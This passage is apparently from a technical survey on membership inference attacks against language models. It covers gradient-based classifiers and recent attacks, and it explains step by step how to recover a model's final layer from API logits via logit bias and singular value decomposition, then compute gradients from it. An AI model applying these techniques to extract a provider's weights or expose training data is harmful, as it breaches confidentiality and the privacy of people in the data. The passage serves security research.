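| 15,000 | 0.776 | 7.7% | 0.763 | 19.5% |

With 1,000 texts of each kind, both classifiers already reach most of their final AUC. The network's TPR nearly quadruples between 1,000 and 10,000 texts, while the logistic regression's TPR shows no clear trend. The figures for 100 texts are very rough, with a 95% interval of ±0.067 on the first AUC.

Most of the signal comes from the layers. On the same model, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.680 with the three input-embedding norms alone, 0.763 with the layer norms alone, and 0.786 with both. Adding the input-embedding norms to the layer norms raised the network's TPR at an FPR of 0.5% only slightly, from 21.1% to 22.0%.

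Wang and colleagues also compared ways of compressing the gradient. Cutting it into 2,000 equal blocks and taking the norms of each, instead of following the model's own divisions, lowered the AUC from 0.786 to 0.743. They then joined the layers' gradients into eight long vectors and shrank each to 512 numbers with a *Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform*, a random linear map that roughly preserves distances between vectors. This gave an AUC of only 0.591.

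They take this as confirmation that the norms contain important information. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because they paired the random map with logistic regression. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, which cannot compute the vector's length, so it could not have recovered the norms from the 512 numbers even though the map roughly preserves them. A neural network might have done better.

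### Does the best possible attack need the weights?

These experiments leave open whether gradients contain evidence of membership that no attack on the loss could find. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, had argued that they do not. Their proof treats the trained parameters as a random draw from a distribution that favors a low total loss on the training set:

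$$P(\theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta, x_i)\right)$$

The temperature *T* describes how random the training is. Under this assumption, adding a text *x* to the training set multiplies the weight of each possible θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/*T*), apart from a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If the attacker knows the rest of the training set, the evidence for membership comes to

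$$s(x) = \frac{\tau(x) - \ell(\theta, x)}{T}$$

where τ(*x*) is roughly the loss one would expect on *x* from a model that had not trained on it. If members and non-members are equally common, the probability of membership is 1/(1 + e^−*s*). With an expected loss of 2.0, an actual loss of 1.5 and *T* = 0.5, *s* is 1 and the probability is 73%. An attacker who does not know the other training data has to average over the possibilities.

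This formula depends on the parameters only through the loss, so an attacker who has the weights has no advantage over one who has only the loss. Reference models help because their loss is an estimate of τ.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption about how the parameters are distributed because it fits a special training procedure, with carefully chosen noise and steps that shrink towards zero. Ordinary SGD takes substantial steps, and its noise comes from the random choice of batches.

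They therefore start from earlier results on where SGD ends up. These assume that the loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, like a bowl, and that training has continued until the parameters only fluctuate around the bottom. Suri and colleagues add the assumption that removing one record changes neither the bowl's curvature nor its lowest loss. Without some small terms due to weight regularization, the score they derive is

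$$\frac{\ell(\theta, x)}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{1}{n}\left\lVert H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta, x)\right\rVert^2 + 2\left(H^{-1}\nabla L_0(\theta)\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta, x)\right]$$

Here λ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and μ is the momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over into the next. *L*₀ is the summed loss on the other training records, divided by *n*. *H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. Multiplying a record's gradient by the inverse of *H* estimates how that record would shift the parameters. The first term in the brackets measures the size of this shift, and the second compares its direction with that of the shift from all the other training data.

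The one-parameter example, with the curvature set to 1, shows why both terms matter. For the member with a gradient of 4, the other two members' gradients sum to −4, which cancels it, so ∇*L*₀ is −4/3. The terms in the brackets are 16/3 and −32/3, which add up to −5.33. For the non-member with a gradient of 2, the training gradients sum to zero, so ∇*L*₀ is zero and the brackets contain 4/3, or 1.33. The minus sign in front of the brackets gives the member the higher score, although its gradient is twice as large. A member's gradient can be any size as long as the rest of the training data balances it, and GradNorm doesn't account for this balance because it uses only the gradient's size.

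Computing the score requires access to the model's weights, because it uses gradients and the Hessian. Suri and colleagues tested the score on small models, in an attack they called the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). They compared it mainly with LiRA, an attack by Carlini, Chien and colleagues that trains many shadow models with and without the record and compares their losses. On a network that classifies shopping records, IHA had an AUC of 0.703 and identified 13.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, compared with 0.644 and 4.7% for LiRA. The results were close on two image datasets, and LiRA had the higher AUC on one of them, at 0.568 compared with 0.542 for IHA.

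A further experiment tested the terms separately on a smaller version of the shopping data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the size of the pull alone identified 1.0% of members, and the comparison with the other data alone identified 2.6%. Together they identified 17.6%, and adding the loss raised this to 20.0%.

IHA must know every other record in the training set, which gives it a large advantage over most attacks. To test whether this explained its success, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to an attack that uses only losses and trains 100 extra models for each record. That attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA, so the weights seem to have contributed something. When they relaxed the requirement to know all the other records, IHA's performance fell severely. They present IHA as a tool for developers who audit their own models.

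The theorem does not quantify how much the weights help, and Suri and colleagues write that the gap between their attack and the best possible one without weights remains unknown. The theorem also applies poorly to language models, which are rarely trained with plain SGD or until their parameters settle. The underlying formula for SGD's noise requires each record's loss to be close to the average, but the loss on texts varies widely with their difficulty. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix kept nearly all of IHA's performance, but took 85 seconds per record on a network with a single hidden layer of 32 units.

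### Attacks from 2026

Newer attacks on language models keep the classifier but use features intended to work better. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) changes the model slightly and observes the effect. Nasr and colleagues had tried something similar in *federated learning*, where several parties train a shared model on their own private data. A malicious participant pushes the shared model towards a higher loss on a target record. If another participant has that record, the next round of training sharply reduces the record's gradient again. On DenseNet, this manipulation raised the attack's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.7%.

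In G-Drift, the attacker takes a question and an answer and makes one step of gradient *ascent*, which raises the loss on the answer's first token, with no further training. The features are the loss, the token's logit and the hidden state's projection onto a fixed random direction, each measured before and after the step, plus the distance the hidden state moved. A logistic regression turns these seven numbers into a score.

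Ranjan and colleagues tested it on three models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters and three sets of 1,000 question-answer pairs, half of them members. AUCs ranged from 0.900 to 0.9998. However, they had fine-tuned the models on the members to make them memorize the facts, so the results are little evidence of how well the attack works on pretraining data.

The non-members also differed from the members because some were facts from after the model's pretraining and others were questions with plausible but wrong answers. An attack could classify many of them correctly by detecting recent or false statements. Ranjan and colleagues still treat members and non-members as coming from the same distribution because they share a format and subject area. Their ablation also casts doubt on the role of the gradient step. Removing all the measurements taken after that step lowered the AUC on the Llama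 model and WikiMIA questions only from 0.960 to 0.950.

*AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns instead of gradients. A language model's attention heads determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The attack collects these patterns from all layers, measures how they change under small perturbations, and trains a classifier on the results. According to the paper, the signals carry over between datasets and model architectures and improve attacks that extract training text.

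*From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced gradient deviation scores (GDS), the closest successor to the classifiers of Wang and colleagues. GDS uses the added matrices from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside each weight matrix. The attacker adds these pairs without training them and computes their gradients in one backward pass. Only one matrix in each pair is useful, because the other's gradient is zero before training.

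GDS computes eight features from each remaining gradient. Two measure its size, two measure how far its largest entries lie from the centre of the matrix, and four measure how concentrated or uneven it is. LLaMA-7B has seven such gradients in each of its 32 layers, giving 1,792 features per text. GDS then trains a small neural network on 30% of the labeled texts and tests it on the other 70%.

On LLaMA-7B, GDS had an AUC of 0.96 on WikiMIA and 0.97 to 0.99 on three sets of books and scientific papers. Its scores were lower on MIMIR. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GDS scored 0.57 on web pages and 0.65 on Wikipedia, where Min-K% scored 0.68. It scored 0.92 on GitHub code, but the zlib test scored 0.91 there without any training.

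Zhang and colleagues checked for one kind of distribution shift. All the non-members in WikiMIA date from 2023, so the researchers deleted every year from the texts and ran the test again. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.84. The years had therefore supplied part of the signal, and the texts still contained names and events that also date an article. The researchers did not test how well a classifier could separate members from non-members using the words alone.

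In a transfer test, a classifier trained on the scientific papers had an AUC of 0.66 on WikiMIA, and one trained on WikiMIA had an AUC of 0.68 on the papers. Both scores are above chance, but a general sign of membership should have transferred better. On MIMIR, GDS scored 0.95 on the Pile's mathematics problems with LLaMA-7B. This result is harder to explain as membership, because Meta's published list of LLaMA's training sources does not include the mathematics dataset.

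To train GDS without known members, Zhang and colleagues also used Min-K%++'s labels for the 310 WikiMIA texts it classified most confidently. This gave an AUC of 0.86 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.82 for Min-K%++ alone.

Evidence of membership was strongest in different layers for different attacks, which matters for an attacker who can recover only the final layer. On AlexNet, Nasr and colleagues got 75.1% accuracy from the last layer's gradient and 72.6% from the fourth-to-last, and combining all four gave 75.15%. In GDS, the features that differed most between members and non-members came mainly from the lower layers, closest to the input.

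## Recovering a hidden final layer from logits

An attacker with only logit access can recover most of a model's final layer *W*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al.) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson et al.) independently reported this in March 2024. Both attacks exploit the *softmax bottleneck*, a limit on language models' outputs that researchers had described in 2018. A similar method from 2021 could recover a private final layer only if the rest of the model was public.

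### Why logits lie in a small space

For each prompt, LLaMA 7B computes 32,000 logits from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The logit vector is a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of *W*, with the entries of the hidden state as the weights. Every logit vector the model produces therefore lies in the 4,096-dimensional space that these columns span.

A toy model with four tokens and *h* = 2 shows the effect. The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

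| Token | Row of *W* | Logit, hidden state (2, 1) | Logit, hidden state (1, 3) | Logit, hidden state (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| moon | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| hat | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The third logit vector is exactly twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two vectors, so the attacker can infer that the hidden state has two entries.

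### The recovery, step by step

1. The attacker sends *n* different prompts, with *n* larger than *h*, and puts the logit vectors side by side in a matrix *Q*. Each column is *W* times a hidden state, so *Q* = *W·H*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. The attacker sees *Q* but neither of its factors.
2. The attacker computes the *singular value decomposition* of *Q*, a standard factorization into *U*, Σ and *V*ᵀ. The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions, and the *singular values* in Σ measure how much of the data lies along each one.
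3. Only *h* singular values should differ from zero. Rounding errors make the others slightly positive, so the attacker looks for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, and takes the number of values before that drop as *h*.
4. The attacker keeps the first *h* directions and multiplies each by its singular value. The result is the recovered layer:

$$\tilde W = U\Sigma = W \cdot A, \qquad A = H V$$

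Multiplying both sides of *W·H* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ by *V* gives the formula for *A*. The attacker doesn't know *A*, because it depends on the hidden states, but *A* is an invertible *h* × *h* matrix if the prompts are varied enough.

In the toy model, the singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0, which gives *h* = 2. The recovered layer is

$$\tilde W = \begin{pmatrix} 3.46 & 1.41 \\ 1.73 & -2.83 \\ 5.20 & -1.41 \\ 1.73 & 4.24 \end{pmatrix} = W \begin{pmatrix} 3.46 & 1.41 \\ 1.73 & -2.83 \end{pmatrix}$$

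These numbers are very different from those in *W*, but they have the same structure. The row for *moon* is still the sum of the rows for *mat* and *sofa*, apart from rounding. Multiplying this matrix by the vector (0.58, 0) gives the logits 2, 1, 3 and 1, just as multiplying *W* by the true hidden state (2, 1) does. The attacker has recovered the layer and the hidden states in a different coordinate system.

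Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models. To measure the error, they found the linear transformation that best aligned the recovered matrix with the true *W*, then took the root-mean-square difference between the entries of the two matrices.

| Model | True *h* | Recovered *h* | Error in *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
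| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

A randomly initialized matrix has an error of about 2 × 10⁻², more than 30 times the largest error in the table. The alignment step cannot explain the low errors in the table, even though it fits 16.8 million numbers for LLaMA 7B. A random 4,096-dimensional space would capture only about 13% of the sum of squared entries in that model's final layer, so aligning a wrong matrix would barely reduce the error.

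The recovered size was clearly wrong only for GPT-2 Small, because about a dozen of its 768 dimensions contribute so little that they are lost to rounding at the default precision. They reappear when the model runs at higher precision. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, as many services do to save memory, did not meaningfully change the recovered size.

### What remains unknown about the layer

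The attacker cannot find *A* just by sending more prompts. Suppose a second model has the toy model's final layer with every entry doubled, and hidden states half as large. It gives the same logits for every prompt. More generally, for any invertible matrix *S*, a final layer *WS*⁻¹ with hidden states *S·g* gives the same logits as *W* with hidden states *g*:

$$(W S^{-1})(S g) = W g$$

This ambiguity would disappear if a real transformer could never produce the hidden states *S·g*. Carlini and colleagues prove that it can, at least when *S* is a rotation. The earlier layers can add their outputs in rotated coordinates and undo the rotation when they read their inputs. Transformers also contain normalization steps, which rescale vectors to a standard length, but a rotation leaves lengths unchanged and so does not interfere with them. (LayerNorm, one common type of normalization, allows only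 some rotations.)

For a model with *h* = 4,096, the recovery leaves all 16.8 million entries of *A* unknown. In principle, the attacker could determine *A* up to a rotation, which would leave about 8.4 million unknown numbers. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes what this would take. The last normalization step puts every hidden state on a sphere, apart from a learned scaling and shift, and a linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid. The logits therefore lie on an ellipsoid inside the *h*-dimensional space, and its exact shape determines *A* up to a rotation.

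But fitting the ellipsoid takes at least *h*(*h* + 3)/2 logit vectors, or 8.4 million for *h* = 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of *h*. Finlayson and colleagues succeeded on a model with 1 million parameters and *h* = 64. By extrapolating their running times, they estimated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, querying gpt-3.5-turbo would have cost about $150,000.

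They see this difficulty as useful. Each model has its own ellipsoid, so someone who knows it can check whether a given set of logprobs came from that model, and an outsider has no known practical way to fake them. The simpler *h*-dimensional space also identifies a model, but anyone who has recovered it can easily fake logprobs that fit.

It might also be possible to find *A* if the provider stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits, because only one choice of *A* should turn the recovered matrix into one with only allowed values. Carlini and colleagues note that finding that choice is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is efficient in every case, and they leave it to future work.

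### From logprobs to full logits

Within a prompt, logprobs differ from logits by the same amount for every token, but that amount varies between prompts. Using logprobs directly would usually add a spurious dimension, along which all the logits rise or fall together. Subtracting each vector's average over the vocabulary removes this offset. In the toy model, the logits 2, 1, 3 and 1 give logprobs of −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49. Subtracting the average from either set gives 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −0.75.

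The recovery then works as before, except that every column of the recovered *W* averages zero. The missing averages add the same amount to every token's logit, so they never affect the probabilities.

A bigger obstacle is that services return only a few logprobs. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's service returned the top five, and users could set a logit bias from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens. A large bias can push any token into the top five, but it also changes every logprob, because the softmax divides by a sum that includes the biased token.

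Carlini and colleagues get around this with a *reference token*, usually the most likely token *R*, which stays in the top five without a bias. Both tokens' logprobs in a single response include the same normalizing term, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If *y* stands for the returned logprobs and *B* for the bias on token *i*, the difference between the original logits is

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

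(The formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign for *B*.)

Suppose the toy service shows only the top two logprobs. For the first prompt, these belong to *moon* and *mat*. Adding 10 to the logit of *sofa* makes the service return −0.0005 for *sofa* and −8.0005 for *moon*. The difference is 8, and subtracting the bias of 10 gives −2, which matches the difference between the original logits of 1 for *sofa* and 3 for *moon*.

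With five logprobs per response, each query compares four new tokens with the reference. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Both groups also found a formula that does without the reference token and so recovers five logits per query. However, a large bias makes the five probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, and the formula depends on the tiny remainder, which rounding errors can swamp. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, it was both less precise and less efficient:

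| What the service returns | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top five logprobs | No reference token | 0.64 | 11.5 |
| Top logprob only | Small bias on one token | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs | Simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No logprobs | Best search | 3.7 | 18.0 |

All of these methods need a logit bias. When only the top logprob is visible, the attacker lowers another token's logit by 1 and measures how much more likely the top token becomes, which depends on that other token's probability. Without any logprobs, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it instead of the usual top token. The bias at which this happens equals the gap between the two logits. The best search adjusts the biases of many tokens at once.

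Carlini and colleagues reduced the cost further by collecting logits for several prompts in one query. They gave one token such a large bias that the model wrote it over and over, and gave four other tokens a smaller bias that kept them in the top five. Each repetition lengthened the context, so each position worked as a new prompt and revealed four more logits.

OpenAI's service also returned slightly different results when Finlayson and colleagues repeated a query, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. Mixing results from different copies would corrupt a logit vector, so the researchers left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between those tokens' logprobs to identify which copy had produced each result. This left room for only three new tokens per query. They estimated that a complete vector would take an average of 133,000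 queries with four copies.

An attacker needs complete logit vectors only until the final layer is known. After that, a new logit vector has *h* unknowns, the entries of its hidden state in the attacker's coordinates, plus the normalizing constant if the service returns logprobs. The attacker can therefore compute the whole vector from the values for about *h* tokens.

Suppose a new prompt gives the toy model logits of 0 for *mat* and 2 for *sofa*. With *a* and *b* as the entries of the hidden state in the attacker's coordinates, the first two rows of the recovered layer give

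$$3.46a + 1.41b = 0, \qquad 1.73a - 2.83b = 2$$

The solution is *a* = 0.23 and *b* = −0.57. Multiplying the other two rows by these values gives logits of 2 for *moon* and −2 for *hat*, without querying the service for either token.

For a model with *h* = 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries per vector from at least 20,000 to about 800. The reduction matters for membership tests because they need a separate vector at every position in a text.

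### Tests on OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models in early 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct hidden size for each one.

| Model | *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Error in *W* | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not run | $12 (estimate) |
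| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not run | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not run | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the full layers of ada and babbage for under $20 in total, checked the results with OpenAI, and deleted the data. The paper's main text suggests that the full recovery worked on all five models, but the results table indicates that they didn't attempt it on the last three, to keep those models' weights secure. The $2,000 cost for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is therefore a projection from the model's size. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

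Finlayson and colleagues estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo without OpenAI's help. They collected nearly 6,000 logit vectors and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true size was 4,096, reasoning that developers usually choose powers of two and that about 500 corrupted vectors would explain the excess. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650. The power-of-two argument is weak, since babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656.

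### Rankings without probabilities

A service might hide the probabilities and show only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that complete rankings still reveal the final layer approximately. The attacker replaces each logit with the token's position in the ranking, subtracts the average position, and computes the same singular value decomposition. Tokens whose logits rise and fall together also move up and down the ranking together, so the rankings preserve much of the logits' structure.

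The proof that this works assumes that the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the logits of most tokens did vary by about the same amount, but the hidden states were only roughly Gaussian. The attack still worked on these real hidden states, though less well than on simulated Gaussian ones.

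Short rankings reveal much less about the layer. For comparison, a sister model was trained on a slightly different version of the Pile. The attacker's estimate was closer to the true layer than the sister model's layer was only once the rankings covered roughly 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens. But if a service lets users ban tokens, they can recover a complete ranking even if the service never displays one. They can ban the top token to find the second, ban that to find the third, and so on.

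Even the best estimate was far too coarse to reproduce the rankings the model can produce. Finlayson and colleagues prove that constructing a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard. The set of rankings a model can produce is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. After a single training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the updated model could not produce any of the 100 complete rankings they had collected from the original.

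### The layers that stay hidden

None of these methods recovers anything before the final layer. In LLaMA 7B, *W* has 131 million entries, about 2% of the model's parameters. The attention and feed-forward weights in its 32 transformer layers remain unknown. The recovery works because the final layer is a single matrix multiplication. The earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, also consider full parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

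An attacker with much more access can recover parts of an inner layer. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked single feed-forward blocks inside small image classifiers. They changed a block's input slightly in many directions and measured how its output curved. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the block's first-layer weight vectors with an average cosine similarity above 0.91 (1 is a perfect match). They could set the block's input directly and read its output, whereas a language model's user can choose only tokens and sees the result only after all the remaining layers have processed it.

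Another approach is to imitate the missing layers. In *Clone What You Can't Steal*, Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025) recover the final layer as above, use it unchanged in a new "student" model, and train the student's other layers to match the target's outputs on public text. They tested this on distilGPT-2 (81 million parameters) and assumed the service returns more than *h* exact logits per query. They report that a student with six layers, as many as the target, had hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the target's and a *perplexity* 7% higher.

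Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The target scored 1,826, which means it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. The student scored 1,959. Models of this size normally score far lower on Wikipedia text, which suggests a problem with the evaluation. The student's predictions also differed greatly from the target's. The reported divergence was 15.7, and identical probabilities would give 0.

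Even a much better imitation would not give a membership attacker the target model's missing gradients. The imitation's inner layers would have their own weights, so the attacker could only compute gradients for those weights, not for the target's.

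## Computing gradients from the recovered layer to test membership

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's final layer, but suggested that knowing the layer might improve other attacks on the same model. As far as Wang and colleagues know, ModelStealing was the first membership attack to use the recovered layer. They simulated the attack on the open Pythia models, assuming that the attacker can get the full logits for any prompt.

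The attack works because the final layer's gradient depends only on the hidden state and the error in the model's prediction. From the logits, the attacker can compute the error exactly and recover the hidden state in the attacker's own coordinates. The gradient of any earlier layer also depends on weights that the attacker doesn't have.

### From logits to a gradient

The attacker recovers the layer $\tilde W = W \cdot A$ once, where *A* is the unknown invertible matrix. The attacker then processes each text in four steps:

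1. At every position *t*, the attacker obtains the logits $z_t$ that the model computes for the next token.
2. The attacker multiplies the logits by the pseudo-inverse $\tilde W^{+}$, a matrix that undoes multiplication by $\tilde W$. The true logits are $W g_t$, which is the same as $\tilde W A^{-1} g_t$, so the result is $\tilde g_t = A^{-1} g_t$, the hidden state in the attacker's coordinates.
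3. The attacker turns the logits into probabilities and subtracts 1 from the probability of the token that really came next. This gives the prediction error $r_t$, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary.
4. The attacker multiplies every entry of $r_t$ by every entry of $\tilde g_t$. This *outer product* is a matrix of the same shape as the final layer. Adding up the matrices from all positions gives the recovered gradient.

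This works because of the chain rule. The loss at one position is the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits, minus the logit of the true token. A small increase in one logit raises the first term by that increase times the token's probability. If the token is the true one, the subtracted term also rises by the full increase, which accounts for the 1 in step 3. The prediction error is therefore the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. Each logit is a row of *W* times the hidden state, so changing entry *k* of a row changes that token's logit by $g_k$ times as much. Multiplying the two derivatives and summing over positions gives the true gradient, $\sum_t r_t g_t^\top$.

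The attacker has $\tilde g_t$ instead of $g_t$, which gives

$$\sum_t r_t\, \tilde g_t^{\top} = \sum_t r_t \left(A^{-1} g_t\right)^{\top} = \Big(\sum_t r_t\, g_t^{\top}\Big) A^{-\top} = \nabla_W \ell \cdot A^{-\top}$$

Here $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*. Wang and colleagues state this result for a single logit vector (Lemma 1), but it also holds for a whole text because *A* is the same at every position.

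Logprobs work as well as logits, because the constant that separates the two does not affect the prediction error. The attacker only has to center each vector before step 2, as when recovering the layer.

### An example with three tokens

A model has a three-token vocabulary and *h* = 2. The second column below shows its final layer, and the third shows the layer the attacker recovered. The matrix *A* has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The hidden state is (2, 1), and the next token in the text is *mat*.

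| Token | Row of *W* | Row of the recovered layer | Logit | Probability | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.245 | −0.755 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| moon | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

Someone with the weights would multiply the error by the true hidden state:

$$\nabla_W \ell = \begin{pmatrix} -0.755 \\ 0.090 \\ 0.665 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1.511 & -0.755 \\ 0.180 & 0.090 \\ 1.330 & 0.665 \end{pmatrix}$$

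Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step on this text would move the row for *mat* towards the hidden state and the other two rows away from it. This would make *mat* more likely in this context.

The attacker first needs a hidden state that fits the recovered layer. The row for *sofa* shows that its second entry is 1, and the row for *mat* shows that its two entries add up to 2, so it is (1, 1). The recovered gradient is

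$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.755 \\ 0.090 \\ 0.665 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.755 & -0.755 \\ 0.090 & 0.090 \\ 0.665 & 0.665 \end{pmatrix} = \nabla_W \ell \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last matrix is $A^{-\top}$. It subtracts the second entry of each row from the first, which turns the row for *moon* from (1.330, 0.665) into (0.665, 0.665).

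### How the unknown matrix changes the norms

Multiplying by $A^{-\top}$ can change the size of a gradient, and it changes some gradients more than others. This table compares the text above with another text under the same model and the same recovered layer:

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| True hidden state | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Logits of *mat*, *sofa* and *moon* | 2, 1, 3 | 1, −1, 0 |
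| Next token | mat | moon |
| Loss | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Hidden state in the attacker's coordinates | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 2-norm of the true gradient | 2.26 | 1.43 |
| 2-norm of the recovered gradient | 1.43 | 2.26 |

The recovered gradients reverse the order of the two texts. A test like GradNorm, which treats a small gradient as a sign of membership, would rate the second text as the likelier member with the true gradients, but the first with the recovered ones. The order also reverses under the 1-norm and the infinity-norm.

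Wang and colleagues' lemma allows any invertible *A*, although their paper's introduction describes the layer as recovered "up to a rotation". Carlini and colleagues narrowed *A* down to a rotation only on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. A rotation would preserve the 2-norm but would still change the other two norms. For example, turning the vector (1, 1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which has the same length but a 1-norm of 1.41 instead of 2.

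In a real attack, *A* depends on the prompts that the attacker used to recover the layer. If the columns of *H* are the hidden states for those prompts, the singular value decomposition gives $AA^\top = HH^\top$, so the 2-norm of the recovered gradient at one position is

$$\lVert r_t \rVert \cdot \sqrt{g_t^{\top} \left(HH^{\top}\right)^{-1} g_t}$$

The square root is small if the hidden state points in a direction that was common among the recovery prompts, and large if it points in an unusual one. The recovered norm therefore depends partly on how much a text resembles the prompts the attacker chose, which need not be related to membership.

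### Why a classifier can still learn from the features

A classifier can still use the recovered gradients because *A* is the same for every text. In the example, for both texts, adding the two entries in any row of the recovered gradient gives the first entry in the same row of the true gradient, and the second entries are equal. If the true entries would help a classifier, it can learn to add the recovered ones without being given *A*.

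The same holds for any weighted sum. If a matrix of weights *M* gives a useful score when applied to the true gradient, the weights *MA* give exactly the same score when applied to the recovered gradient. A logistic regression can therefore, in principle, do as well on the recovered gradient as on the true one. It may still find a different rule, because with limited data the usual training methods tend to find rules with small weights, and the size of a rule's weights depends on the coordinates. The argument does not cover norms, which are not weighted sums. The norms of the recovered gradient can still help if members and non-members happen to differ in them, but they are not the norms that an attacker with the model's weights would use.

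The attacker must use the same recovered layer throughout. Recovering it again from other prompts would give a different *A*, and a classifier trained on gradients in the old coordinates would be unreliable on gradients in the new ones.

### Compressing the gradient

The recovered gradient is too large to give to a classifier. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, it has about 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or roughly 206 million numbers per text. Wang and colleagues shrink each column to 512 numbers with a Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, the kind of random map they had also tried on the full gradient. The result is a matrix of 512 rows and 4,096 columns, or 2.1 million numbers. A typical map to 512 dimensions changes a column's length by only about 3%.

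They compress the columns separately so that the effect of *A* stays simple. The random map Π mixes rows, while $A^{-\top}$ mixes columns, so the order of the two operations does not matter:

$$\Pi \left(\nabla_W \ell \cdot A^{-\top}\right) = \left(\Pi\, \nabla_W \ell\right) A^{-\top}$$

In the three-token example, a random map might add the rows for *mat* and *moon* and subtract the row for *sofa*. This turns the true gradient into (−0.36, −0.18) and the recovered one into (−0.18, −0.18). Adding the two recovered entries still gives the first true entry. If the attacker had instead joined all the columns into one long vector before projecting it, the map would have mixed the columns, and no such simple rule would undo *A*.

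Wang and colleagues slightly overstate what this design does when they write that it helps the classifier learn the change of basis implicitly and so "access the true gradient". Carlini and colleagues proved that two models can have different final layers and identical outputs. The two models' true gradients would differ, but an attacker using the same prompts would get the same features from both, so the features don't determine the true gradient. The classifier can learn a rule that works in the attacker's coordinates, which is all it needs.

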